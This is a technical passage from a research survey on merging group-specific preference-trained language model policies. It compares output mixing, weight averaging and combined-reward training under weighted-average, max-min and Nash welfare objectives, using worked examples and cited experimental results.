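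The exact mixture avoids a because both continuations of a have a lower average reward across the two groups than b. If the reference policy gives a and b equal probability and then gives c and d equal probability, the group policies are optimal with β = 1 for these rewards: A gets 0.59 from "a, c" and −1.61 from "a, d", B gets the reverse, and both get 0 from b. Each continuation of a therefore has an average reward of −0.51, compared with 0 for b. Combined-reward training favors b because the reward model scores complete responses. Token-level mixing reproduces the reference policy exactly in this example, so it loses the entire gain from training.

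The exact probability of a next token s has an additional factor:

π(s) ∝ Π_i π_i(s)^(w_i) · F(s), with F(s) = Σ_z Π_i π_i(z | s)^(w_i),

where z runs over all possible continuations after s. F(s) is 1 if the groups agree about everything that follows and smaller if they disagree. Here F(a) = 0.6 and F(b) = 1. The token-level rule leaves F out, so it enters contested territory too often. It does no harm if the groups would disagree equally after every possible token, because F is then the same for all of them and cancels.

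The same factor appears in other work on decoding. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) calls it a future correction and proves, for a target built from a single reward, that the uncorrected rule is exact only at the last token. Computing the correction requires a sum over every possible continuation. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) expresses the best next-token probabilities through soft Q-values, which score a partial response by how well the reference policy's possible completions would do. Each group policy already contains that group's soft Q-values, and token-level mixing in effect averages them. In the example, the soft Q-value of a is 0 for both groups, because the completions each group likes make up for the ones it doesn't. For the averaged reward, it is log 0.6 ≈ −0.51. The average of the groups' soft Q-values is too high because each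 group's value relies on completions that the other group disfavors.

The size of this error is measurable without knowing F. Let Z_t be the sum of the products Π_i π_i(s)^(w_i) over all tokens s at step t, before rescaling. If the developer samples whole responses with the token-level rule, the exact mixture differs from that sample only by a weight on each response, equal to the product of its Z_t values. In the example, responses that start with a have a weight of 0.6 and the others have a weight of 1. Resampling the responses in proportion to their weights turns 0.5 into 0.375. The loss from token-level mixing, in units of β, is

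log(average weight) − average(log weight),

which is log 0.8 − 0.5·log 0.6 ≈ 0.032 here. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) computes weights of this sort for a similar whole-response target. It adds up logarithms token by token, because the raw products become too small for a computer to represent after a few hundred tokens.

Resampling works well when the weights are similar, but if they vary widely, as they may for long responses and strongly opposed groups, a few responses dominate the sample. *Sampling for Quality* (2026), which derives the same kind of lookahead factor for reward-guided decoding, uses sequential Monte Carlo instead. This method generates many partial responses in parallel, periodically dropping those with low weights and copying those with high ones. It takes several times as much computation as ordinary generation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by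 token may reduce performance and leave better sampling methods to later work.

### Averaging parameters instead of outputs

Weight averaging departs further from the identity, but for small parameter changes it closely follows output mixing. The argument that Rame and colleagues make for averaged predictions also works for logits. Let h(θ) be the network's logits for the next token, given some text and the parameters θ, and let θ̄ = Σ_i λ_i·θ_i be the averaged parameters. Near θ̄, each group policy's logits are

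h(θ_i) = h(θ̄) + J·(θ_i − θ̄) + (terms of order ‖θ_i − θ̄‖²),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters. The weighted average of these equations has a middle term of J·Σ_i λ_i·(θ_i − θ̄). This is zero, because the deviations from an average cancel. What remains is

Σ_i λ_i·h(θ_i) = h(θ̄) + (terms of order ‖θ_i − θ̄‖²).

Halving the distance between the group policies therefore cuts the error to about a quarter of its size. Weight averaging also omits the factor F, because the method it approximates works one token at a time and so omits F.

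The squared terms vanish if the logits depend linearly on the parameters that differ, as they do when the group policies differ only in a final linear layer. They don't vanish when training changes two parameters that the network multiplies together. For two policies with parameters (q1, k1) and (q2, k2), the product of the averaged parameters differs from the average of the products by (q1 − q2)·(k1 − k2)/4. This affects LoRA adapters, because LoRA adds a matrix B·A to the original parameters and trains both factors. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) averages adapters tensor by tensor, which introduces this error even in a network that is otherwise linear. A developer can avoid it by averaging the products B·A, but the resulting adapter is larger.

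### When no average is optimal

Shi and colleagues prove that sometimes no average of the group policies' parameters gives the best policy for a weighted average of the groups' rewards, so the second hypothesis behind rewarded soups does not hold in general. Their counterexample has three responses, three groups, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. Each group gives a reward of 1 to its own favorite response and 0 to the others. The network has a first layer of three numbers, sets any negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a 3×3 matrix in the second layer. Each group's policy uses its own entry in both layers, which gives that group's favorite a logit of 1 and the other responses a logit of 0.

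Averaging the parameters with interpolation weights λ1, λ2 and λ3 scales the entries in both layers. The merged network multiplies the two layers, so its logits are λ1², λ2² and λ3². For group weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, plus any constant t. Because the interpolation weights sum to one, matching these logits would require the square roots of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 to sum to one. They already sum to 1.39 at t = 0, and a larger t raises the sum, so no choice of λ works. Averaging the logits with the group weights gives the optimal logits directly.

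The theorem doesn't show that the loss is large. Setting λ equal to the group weights loses 0.0047 in this example, about 13% of what training gains, and the best possible λ reduces the loss only slightly.

In worse cases, averaging the weights of two policies destroys what an attention layer has learned, even though the policies behave identically. Attention layers set how much one token draws on another by multiplying a query q by a key k. The product is 1 when q = k = 1 and also when q = k = −1, so networks with these values behave the same. Averaging them gives q = k = 0, and the product becomes 0.

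Shi and colleagues took two T5-large models, one trained to give relevant answers and the other factual ones, and merged them by mixing their outputs and by averaging their weights. The two methods performed comparably. They then reversed the signs of the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one model, which doesn't change its outputs. Weight averaging became noticeably worse, while output mixing was unaffected.

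### Why a shared start helps

Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a sign flip. Two group policies that start from q = k = 1 and move a little in opposite directions might reach q = k = 1.1 and q = k = 0.9. The average of their products qk is then 1.01, close to the 1.00 obtained by averaging q and k first and then multiplying. To reach q = k = −1, the parameters would have to pass through zero, where the layer does nothing and the rewards would probably suffer. Rame and colleagues note more generally that pre-training keeps fine-tuned parameters from drifting apart, and linear mode connectivity is common among models fine-tuned from one pre-trained network.

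Merging can fail even when policies start from the same random parameters. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a test on a simulated running robot, where two teachers weighted the same two rewards 60/40 and 40/60. The researchers trained one control policy per teacher from the same initial parameters, without pre-training. Averages of the two policies gave no adequate compromise, even though the teachers' weights were similar. Training from scratch probably moved the parameters so far that the first-order argument no longer applied.

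Distance from the trained models matters after pre-training too. Shi and colleagues tested group weights such as 3 and −2 on a helpful and a harmless model, which reverses the preference for harmlessness. Output mixing still produced fluent and increasingly harmful text. The weight-averaged model, whose parameters were extrapolated far beyond both models, kept repeating the word "Start". No developer would give a group of users a negative weight, but the test shows how abruptly weight averaging can fail once the parameters move too far from the trained models.

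Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, reduce the distance by merging during training. Every m steps, their method averages the group policies' parameters and restarts all of them from the average. With m = 1, each group policy takes one step from the same parameters ρ, reaching ρ − η·∇ℓ_i, where ℓ_i is group i's training loss and η is the step size. The weighted average of these points is

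ρ − η·Σ_i w_i·∇ℓ_i,

which is one step of combined-reward training. If m equals the total number of steps T, the method is rewarded soups. The two orders are therefore the ends of one scale, and the difference between them comes entirely from how far the group policies drift between merges. The match at m = 1 is exact for plain gradient descent. Optimizers that rescale each group's steps separately would break it.

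They also bound how far the final policy falls short of the best combined one. The bound contains a term proportional to (m − 1)², which disappears when the policies merge after every step. Another term grows with the disagreement between objectives, defined as the loss at the best shared policy minus the average of the lowest losses each objective could reach alone. In the running example this disagreement is 0.42. The bound shrinks as training continues if m is fixed, but for rewarded soups m grows with T, and the bound gets worse with longer training. The proof assumes bowl-shaped losses, which neural networks do not have, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

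### Measuring the errors

To find out how large these errors are in practice, a developer could run the following experiment:

1. Fix the group reward models, the reference policy and β. Train one policy per group and one policy on the weighted average of the rewards, each with several random seeds.
2. Sample responses to the same prompts from the combined-reward policy, from output mixing and from weight averaging.
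3. Score each method by its average combined reward minus β times its divergence from the reference policy. The method with the higher score is closer to the optimum, whichever order it uses.
4. For output mixing, compute the weights from the Z_t values, which isolate the error from working token by token.
5. For weight averaging, compare its next-token probabilities with those of output mixing on the same texts, which isolates the error from averaging parameters.

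The score in step 3 matters because combined-reward training is imperfect too, so a gap between the two methods could come from either one. Most experiments report rewards without the divergence from the reference policy, but a policy can earn a higher reward just by moving further from it. Shi and colleagues couldn't measure the divergence of their merged policies because they always chose the most likely token instead of sampling, so they printed example responses to show that the text had not drifted far.

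The closest existing measurement is by Tsoi and Dönmez. Starting from Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they used a version of DPO that trains one policy on a weighted mix of two objectives, here helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained policies at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For a weight in between, such as 0.3, they averaged the adapters of the two neighboring policies and compared the result with a policy trained directly at 0.3. Using the nearest existing policy unchanged would also avoid further training.

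| Average gap from direct training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the two neighbors | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Using the nearest trained policy | 1.06 | 2.32 |

Averaging halved the gap on harmlessness but did not reduce it on helpfulness. In five of ten comparisons, the difference between the averaged policy and the directly trained policy was too small to detect.

Each policy comes from a single training run, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between runs. The test is also easy for weight averaging because the neighboring policies were trained on similar mixtures of both objectives. Policies trained on one objective alone are five times as far apart in reward weight. If the parameters move in proportion to that weight, the squared error would be 25 times as large. To test merging for group policies, each trained only on its own group's reward, the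 experiment would have to average the two single-objective policies.

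## Which welfare objectives each order can reach

The product identity applies only when the objective is a weighted average of the groups' rewards. A developer may instead prefer the minimum, Nash welfare or something in between, and may apply that welfare function to each response or to averages over many responses. Merging can reach such an objective only if some set of group weights produces the right policy. Whether such weights exist depends mostly on the choice between single responses and averages, and much less on how nonlinear the function is.

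### Weighted averages

Both orders can reach the weighted average of the group rewards. Combined-reward training uses this average as the reward, and output mixing gets the same policy by multiplying the group policies, apart from errors in training and decoding.

The products also cover more ground than one formula suggests. Write

V_i(π) = E_π[r_i] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

for group i's average reward less the penalty. Suppose a developer blends two policies by averaging their probabilities. The blend's average reward is the mean of the two, and its divergence from the reference is no larger than the mean, so each group's V is at least the mean of its two V values. The attainable combinations of V values therefore form a region without dents, and every point on the outer edge of such a region is the best one for some weighted average. So if a policy is Pareto optimal in terms of V, it is a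 product of the group policies for some weights.

Output mixing can therefore reach any objective that depends only on the groups' V values and increases with each of them. The hard part is finding the weights, which usually differ from those in the welfare formula.

### Welfare of each response

With combined-reward training, a developer can use a nonlinear function of each response's rewards as easily as an average, by training directly on the combined scores, as Park and colleagues do. In the running example, training on the per-output minimum produces the policy (0.212, 0.212, 0.576).

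A group policy reveals its group's rewards only up to the constant β · log Z_i(x), which differs between groups and between prompts. The constants cancel in a weighted average, but in a minimum they affect which group counts as worse off for each response. If the developer somehow knows Z_A and Z_B, which are 9.49 and 3.70 in the example, the right policy is

π(y|x) ∝ min_i [Z_i(x) · π_i(y|x)],

and this gives (0.212, 0.212, 0.576) again. Leaving out the constants means taking the smaller of the two groups' probabilities for each response, which gives (0.243, 0.095, 0.662). B's favorite response then loses more than half of its probability.

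No product of the group policies with weights that sum to one gives the right answer either. The best such product puts a weight of about 0.58 on B's policy and achieves only about a third of the gain over the reference policy that comes from training on the per-output minimum. If the exponents can be any numbers, then 2 for A's policy, 3 for B's and −4 for the reference policy give exactly (0.212, 0.212, 0.576), but only because the example has so few responses. If there is a fourth response that gives both groups 0, the per-output minimum treats it like y1 and y2, while the same product makes it about 400 times less likely than either. The decoding rule of Shi and colleagues for other penalties has the same limitation, since it also starts from a weighted average of rewards.

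Merging token by token makes the result worse. In the two-token example, the groups disagree about what should follow *a*. Both groups' policies start with *a* or *b* with equal probability, so a token-level minimum does too. But each continuation of *a* gives one of the groups −1.61, while *b* gives both groups 0, so the policy that is optimal for the per-output minimum starts with *a* only one time in six.

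### Welfare of average rewards

Merging does much better here. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues maximize the lowest average reward of any group minus the KL penalty. The best policy for this objective is a product of group policies.

1. The minimum of several numbers equals their lowest possible weighted average, so min_i E_π[r_i] = min_w Σ_i w_i · E_π[r_i], where w runs over all sets of group weights.
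2. The objective is therefore a game. One player picks π to raise Σ_i w_i · E_π[r_i] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the other picks w to lower it.
3. This quantity is linear in w and concave in π. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, then says that the order of the players' moves doesn't matter, so w can go first.
4. For fixed w, the best π is the product of the group policies with weights w, and its value is β · log Z_w, where Z_w = E_ref[exp(Σ_i w_i·r_i/β)] and E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses.
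5. The right weights are the ones that minimize β · log Z_w.

The last step is a convex problem with one unknown per group, regardless of the language model's size. With many prompts, the developer averages log Z_w over them and uses the same weights for every prompt.

In the running example, β · log Z_w is 2.25 when all the weight is on A and 1.31 when it is all on B. Its minimum, 1.21, is at a weight of about 0.77 on B, where the policy is (0.197, 0.464, 0.339) and both groups have an average reward of about 1.27. The averages are equal because the slope of β · log Z_w with respect to w_i is group i's average reward. At the minimum, every group with a positive weight therefore has the same average, and any group with zero weight has at least that average. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, prove the same property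 for a version that works during generation.

The two minimum rules lead to very different policies, and each policy does worse than the untrained reference by the other rule's standard:

| Policy | y1, y2, y3 | Per-output minimum, less penalty | Minimum of averages, less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Best for per-output minimum | 0.212, 0.212, 0.576 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
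| Best for minimum of averages | 0.197, 0.464, 0.339 | 0.28 | 1.21 |

A developer who asks for "the minimum" without saying which one may therefore end up with a policy that is worse than no training.

The optimal weights in max-min training can be split between groups, because the convex function they minimize can have its minimum in the interior, as it does here. An appendix to *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) incorrectly states that the optimal weights always fall on a single group, which would mean the developer only had to compare the groups' own values of β · log Z. A developer who followed the appendix here would put all the weight on B and get B's own policy. Group A would average only 0.76, and the objective would be 0.49, less than half of what the untrained policy achieves.

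One group gets all the weight only when it remains worst off even under its own policy. In the example, B gets all the weight when β is about 2.47 or more, because training is then too weak to make B better off than A. As β falls toward zero, the weight on B falls toward 2/3.

The KL penalty also makes the optimal policy unique for any given weights. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that without regularization, the right weights give the right value but not necessarily the right policy. In the running example without the penalty, the weights are 1/3 on A and 2/3 on B, and the weighted average is 4/3 for both y2 and y3. Any mixture of the two is therefore optimal for those weights, including a policy that always answers y2 and gives A zero reward. Only the mixture that answers y3 two thirds of the time gives both groups 4/3.

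Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely response, brings the problem back. The max-min policy gives y2 a probability of 0.464, the highest of the three responses, so the system would answer y2 every time and A's average would drop from 1.27 to 0. The developer has to sample for max-min objectives, because the policy balances the groups by varying its answers.

### Nash welfare and power means

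The same approach works for any smooth, concave welfare function W of the groups' average rewards. Near the best policy, a small change in π changes W by the sum of the changes in each group's average, multiplied by the slopes g_i = ∂W/∂u_i. The best policy for W is therefore also the best policy for the reward Σ_i g_i · r_i, with the slopes evaluated at the optimum:

π ∝ π_ref · exp(Σ_i g_i·r_i/β).

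For a weighted average, the slopes are the group weights. For the power mean, g_i = w_i · (W/u_i)^(1−p), so groups with low averages get larger slopes relative to their weights when p is below 1.

The slopes need not sum to one. For p below 1 they sum to more than one unless all the groups have equal averages. The merged policy is then

π ∝ π_ref^(1 − Σ_i g_i) · Π_i π_i^(g_i),

with a small negative exponent on the reference policy. In the running example, equal-weight Nash welfare has slopes of 0.394 for A and 0.634 for B, which sum to 1.028. The policy is (0.298, 0.324, 0.378), and the groups average 1.65 and 1.03. A developer who drops the reference policy and uses the slopes directly as exponents makes a small error here, but the error grows as the groups' averages move apart.

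Xiong and Singh avoid this by subtracting the penalty from each group's reward before combining them. Every group then has the same penalty, so dividing the slopes by their sum gives weights that sum to one, and ordinary output mixing is enough. Their welfare function depends only on the V values, so its best policy lies on the front of weighted products.

### What happens when the zero point moves

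Adding 5 to every reward of group B changes none of B's predicted choices, but it changes most of the best policies:

| Objective | Original rewards | After adding 5 to B's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.384, 0.233, 0.384 | 0.384, 0.233, 0.384 |
| Nash welfare of averages | 0.298, 0.324, 0.378 | 0.546, 0.104, 0.350 |
| Per-output minimum | 0.212, 0.212, 0.576 | 0.705, 0.035, 0.260 |
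| Minimum of averages | 0.197, 0.464, 0.339 | 0.705, 0.035, 0.260 |

Both minimum rules now give A's own policy. B's lowest possible reward is 5 and A's highest is 3, so A always counts as worse off and B has no influence. This affects combined-reward training and merging equally, because the ambiguity is in the comparisons and neither order can remove it.

The objectives differ in how many constants the developer must supply. A per-output minimum requires the gap between the groups' zero points for every prompt. A minimum of averages over prompts requires only the average gap, which is one number for each group except the first. Nash welfare of averages requires one number for every group. The two objectives based on averages need few enough constants for a developer to set them deliberately and publish them.

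One possible zero point is what each group gets from the reference policy. Its advantage is that group policies alone are enough to measure the gains:

E_π[r_i] − E_ref[r_i] = β · (E_π[log(π_i/π_ref)] + KL(π_ref ‖ π_i)).

*One-Shot Safety Alignment* uses this relation for a related problem, maximizing one reward while each of the others must exceed its average under the reference policy by a set margin. It samples responses from the reference policy once, uses the trained policies' log-probabilities for those responses to find the weights, and trains one final policy. In a comparison of predicted and measured safety margins at eight weights, the prediction fell within the confidence interval six times and just below it twice, so a developer can find reasonable weights without training a policy for each candidate.

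In the running example, maximizing the smaller of the two groups' gains over the reference gives B a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.77. The resulting policy is (0.306, 0.315, 0.378). Each group gains only 0.009, which barely justifies the training.

Another zero point comes from ignoring the constants altogether. If the developer sets each group's reward to β · log(π_i/π_ref), the max-min objective turns into

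max_π min_i [−β · KL(π ‖ π_i)],

because the reference policy cancels. Here β · KL(π ‖ π_i) is group i's alignment gap, the shortfall from its own best policy that Chakraborty and colleagues define. So the merged policy minimizes the largest alignment gap, and the developer needs no reward levels at all to find it. In the example the weight on B is 0.53, the policy is about (0.358, 0.258, 0.384), and both gaps are 0.42. With equal weights, B's gap is 0.48 and A's is 0.36.

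This seems the most natural fairness objective for a developer who holds only group policies. Its ethical drawback is that a group that is badly off even under its own best policy gets no extra help, because the objective measures the group's gap from that low point.

Economists and philosophers have long doubted that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Zhong and colleagues' Nash bargaining version avoids such comparisons by measuring each group's gain over a baseline. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), which is about agents that bargain with each other, lists the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as another rule that doesn't depend on the zero point or scale of each party's utility. This rule equalizes each party's gain as a share of its largest possible gain. With KL regularization, however, even Nash welfare depends on the scale of the rewards,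 because the penalty stays fixed when the rewards are scaled up.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, go further and treat the scale as unknowable, because they assume that each agent's optimal policy is the only evidence about its rewards. Without a penalty, this policy stays the same when the rewards double or shift. They first rescale each reward so that the agent's worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1, but their main proposal uses only rankings of policies. A policy's rank for an agent is the fraction of all possible policies that the agent likes less, and a voting rule such as Borda count adds up the ranks. This avoids both conventions, but it requires computing volumes in the space of all policies, which is feasible for small decision problems but not for a language model.

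Policies trained with a known β contain somewhat more information than Alamdari and colleagues assume, because the ratio of two responses' probabilities gives the reward gap in units of β. But whether a gap of 1 means as much to group A as to group B is still a matter of convention.

### Finding the weights by repeated mixing

Minimizing β · log Z_w requires averaging exponentials over the reference policy's responses, and a few rare, very good responses can dominate that average. Xiong and Singh instead search for the weights with an algorithm called MOPO (multi-objective projection optimization). The developer chooses a power mean and a target c, and the target set contains the reward vectors whose power mean is at least c. The practical version runs as follows.

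1. Train one policy per reward, and start with equal weights.
2. Merge the policies by output mixing with the current weights.
3. Generate responses, and use the reward models to estimate the average of each reward.
4. Find the point in the target set closest to these averages. The direction toward it shows which rewards fall short and by how much.
5. Rescale the direction so that its entries sum to one, average it with the directions from earlier rounds, and use the result as the new weights.
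6. Return to step 2.

Each round is a weighted-average problem, which output mixing can solve without training. Xiong and Singh ran seven rounds with 100 training samples each. Their theorems cover a slower version that returns a blend of the policies from all rounds. Its error from stopping early shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.

If the target c equals the highest attainable welfare, the policy closest to the target set is the best one. If c is higher, the algorithm still minimizes Euclidean distance to the target set, but this is a different objective from maximizing welfare. When the welfare function is the minimum, each group's weight then becomes proportional to its shortfall from c. In the running example, the highest attainable value is 1.21, and a target of 1.5 puts 0.72 of the weight on B instead of 0.77. The groups then average 1.40 and 1.19 instead of 1.27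 each. Xiong and Singh bound the loss from a wrong target by (√m + 1) times the error in c, where m is the number of rewards.

The MOPO experiments used LLaMA2-7B with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, which stand in for groups. The welfare function was a power mean with p = 0.5, and its weights took five settings from 0.1/0.9 to 0.9/0.1. The table shows the distance to the target set, averaged over the five settings, so lower is better.

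| Method | Harmless and helpful | Harmless and humorous |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Output mixing with the formula's own weights | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Rewarded soups with the formula's own weights | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Training one policy on the per-output power mean | 1.17 | 2.05 |

MOPO had the lowest distance in nine of the ten cases, though on harmlessness and humor it led plain output mixing by less than 0.01 in two of the five settings. Since MOPO is output mixing with weights found by search, the comparison mainly shows that the weights in a power mean are the wrong exponents for the merge. Rewarded soups might also have improved with searched interpolation weights.

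The poor results of combined-reward training are weak evidence about the order of combining. The power mean is undefined for negative rewards, so the researchers replaced each negative reward with zero. A slightly harmful response and a very harmful one then get the same reward, so training does not favor the milder one. Xiong and Singh suggest this caused the poor results. The baseline also optimized the power mean of each response, while the evaluation score depends on average rewards, so its training objective did not match the evaluation. Shifting the rewards above zero and updating the slopes during training would have made a fairer baseline.

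For the minimum, they compared MOPO with max-min training:

| Method | Harmlessness and humor | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min training | harmlessness 1.530, humor 1.146 | harmlessness −0.135, helpfulness 0.393 |
| MOPO | harmlessness 1.097, humor 1.297 | harmlessness 0.034, helpfulness 0.497 |

The pair with the higher minimum wins, so max-min training wins the first comparison, 1.146 to 1.097, and MOPO wins the second, 0.034 to −0.135. This split is closer to a tie than to the stable and better results Xiong and Singh describe. A tie is still good for MOPO, which needed no new training once the separate policies existed.

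Another experiment came closer to the group setting by simulating two groups that cared about the same two rewards but combined them differently, one with a power mean and the other with the minimum. MOPO's target was the overlap of the two groups' target sets. In seven of ten cases, it came closer to that overlap than a single policy trained on a per-response minimum. This baseline, too, clipped negative rewards in the part of its formula that represented the power mean.

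### Choosing the weights during generation

RMOD, a method from Son and colleagues, solves the max-min problem again every few words as it generates a response. It uses an untrained reference model and a value function for each objective, which predicts the final reward if the reference model finishes the text. At each step, RMOD samples 16 candidate continuations of 16 tokens each and predicts every objective's reward for each one. It then searches for the worst-case weights, starting from equal ones, and adds the continuation with the highest weighted value to the text. RMOD needs no group policies, but it does need reward models, because the value functions learn from their scores. It therefore inherits the reward models' zero points. Son and colleagues normalized the rewards in one of their three datasets.

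RMOD was tested on Gemma-2-2B for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored each response on both objectives, and a response won if its lower score beat the lower score of the reference model's response. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, the same decoding method with equal weights won 57.6%, and a policy trained on the average reward won 54.6%. With about a thousand prompts, RMOD's 1.5-point lead over equal weights could be chance. Rewarded soups and output mixing, each tried with six fixed weight settings, had lower worst-case rewards than decoding with equal weights, but their weights were not optimized for each prompt. With up to ten objectives, such as autonomy and compassion, RMOD stayed ahead of equal weights, although both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

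Son and colleagues write that a strong penalty spreads RMOD's weights evenly and a weak one concentrates them on the worst objective. The exact solution can do the opposite, as in the running example, where a large β put all the weight on B. The even weights probably come from the search. Its steps shrink when the penalty is strong, so after a limited number of steps the weights are still close to their starting values.

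RMOD takes about ten times as long per token as ordinary generation. To avoid this delay, the researchers trained a policy to imitate RMOD's responses, and it won 57.9% of the time at ordinary speed. This suggests that a developer who must ship one model could find the weights by decoding and then train once.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for shaping an already trained policy in general reinforcement learning rather than in language models. A separate network scores each action by its effect on welfare, and the method multiplies the action's probability by a factor that depends on the score. The welfare function is the generalized Gini function, which sorts the parties from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the largest weight. In the running example, applying this function to the groups'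 average rewards, with weights of 2/3 for the worse-off group and 1/3 for the other, gives the product policy with weights 1/3 on A and 2/3 on B. If the worse-off group's weight is 0.77 or more, the result is the max-min policy.

Siddique and colleagues aim to maximize the welfare of expected returns. They argue that the right action depends on the rewards each group has collected so far, so their scoring network tracks these totals. This argument fits per-output welfare better. Fixed weights are enough when only averages over many episodes matter, as the max-min derivation shows, but if each episode's outcome must be fair, the policy's actions have to depend on which group is behind. For a language model, the text so far contains that information, but only a reward or value model can turn it into a score for each group.

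### Which method reaches what

| Objective | Combined-reward training | Output mixing | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Yes | Yes, apart from token-level error | Approximately |
| Nonlinear welfare of each response | Yes, with a zero point for every group and prompt | Not in general | Not in general |
| Minimum of average rewards | Yes, with weights that change during training | Yes, with searched weights | Doubtful |
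| Nash welfare or power mean of average rewards | Yes, with slopes that change during training | Yes, with searched weights and sometimes the reference policy | Doubtful |
| Largest alignment gap | Yes, but needs each group's best attainable value | Yes, from the group policies alone | Doubtful |

Weight averaging is rated "doubtful" wherever the weights need a search. It closely approximates output mixing when parameter changes are small, so some interpolation weights should come near the max-min policy. But max-min weights can be lopsided, and they depend on each group's average reward, which the averaged network may not reproduce. Output mixing has a milder version of this problem. Its "yes" rating applies to mixing over whole responses, and the right weights for token-by-token mixing may differ from those that minimize β · log Z_w. A search that measures rewards on the merged model's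 own responses, as MOPO does, at least corrects the balance between groups.

The max-min derivation gives a way to bound how far a merged model falls short of the max-min optimum. A policy's max-min score is its lowest group average reward minus β times its divergence from the reference policy, and for any weights w, no policy can score higher than β · log Z_w. A developer could estimate a merged model's score from sampled responses and compare it with this upper bound, without training on combined rewards. In the running example, the bound is 1.36 at equal weights and 1.21 at the best weights, so a merged model that scores 1.15 is at most 0.06 below the optimum. However, the estimate of Z_w tends to be too low when β is small and good responses are rare, which makes the merged model look closer to optimal than it is. As a second check, the developer could train one max-min policy on the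 same reward models, since a merged model that scores clearly below that policy can't be optimal.

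## How merging and combined-reward training compare in experiments

Nearly all published comparisons aim for a weighted average of rewards, which both methods can reach in theory. The measured gaps therefore come from imperfect training, token-by-token decoding, parameter averaging or different amounts of drift from the reference policy. The rewards score qualities such as harmlessness or humor, or success at a task, so they only stand in for group preferences.

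### Output mixing on Llama-2-7B

Shi and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. For each task, they trained one specialist per reward with PPO, and trained the combined-reward policies with the same settings. When a task had two rewards, they varied the weights in steps of 0.1. They scored responses to 2,000 test prompts with the same reward models they used in training.

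On summaries of Reddit posts, output mixing mostly did better than both weight averaging and combined-reward training. On an assistant task with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, it beat weight averaging for every pair of rewards, but it did worse than combined-reward training on harmlessness and humor.

The main result comes from combining all three assistant policies with equal weights. The average of the three rewards was 0.44 for output mixing, 12.8% higher than the 0.39 for weight averaging. That percentage depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. If every reward were higher by 1, the same gap would be 3.6%.

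Output mixing did better than weight averaging at seven of the ten weight settings. Weight averaging did better at the other three, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. At every setting, the weight-averaged policy was more helpful but less harmless and less humorous than the output mixture, as if the helpfulness specialist had more than its stated weight. Rame and colleagues' analysis predicts such a tilt when the rewards differ in steepness. Shi and colleagues set the interpolation weights equal to the group weights, so searching over interpolation weights might have narrowed the gap.

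The same results look different next to the specialists' own scores:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humor specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Output mixing, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Weight averaging, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

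The humor specialist alone had a higher average reward than the equal-weight mixture. In the exact theory, the mixture maximizes average reward minus β times its divergence from the reference policy, so the specialist can only have a higher reward if it has drifted further from that policy. It may have, but the mixture may also have lost reward to imperfect training or token-by-token decoding. Shi and colleagues did not measure the merged policies' divergence, so the results fit either explanation. For the same reason, combined-reward training's lead on harmlessness and humor may partly reflect more drift.

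In another test, they deliberately stopped training the specialists early. The specialists were Mistral-7B models trained for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, using DPO with four different penalties. The table shows the average score over five attributes on 200 prompts.

| Penalty | Output mixing | Weight averaging | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 59.5 | 57.8 | 59.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 59.4 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
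| 0.3-divergence | 56.0 | 54.4 | 57.2 |
| 0.5-divergence | 56.4 | 51.7 | 56.9 |

Output mixing beat weight averaging in all four cases and beat the best specialist in two. Weight averaging never beat the best specialist, and with the last two penalties it scored below all three specialists.

### MODPO

MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization) is a form of combined-reward training that works directly from comparisons. The developer first trains a policy π_1 on one objective, which implies the reward r_1 = β · log(π_1/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. The second stage uses the comparisons for the other objective. As in DPO, β times the policy's log-ratio to the reference stands for a reward, here the combined reward w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2. The gap in the second reward between two responses is therefore

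Δr_2 = [β · Δlog(π/π_ref) − w_1 · Δr_1] / w_2,

where Δ means the value for one response minus the value for the other. The developer puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains as usual.

In the running example, the equal-weight policy gives y1 and y3 the same probability, so the first term is zero. Group A's reward is 1 higher for y1 than for y3, so the formula gives (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1, which is group B's reward difference between y1 and y3.

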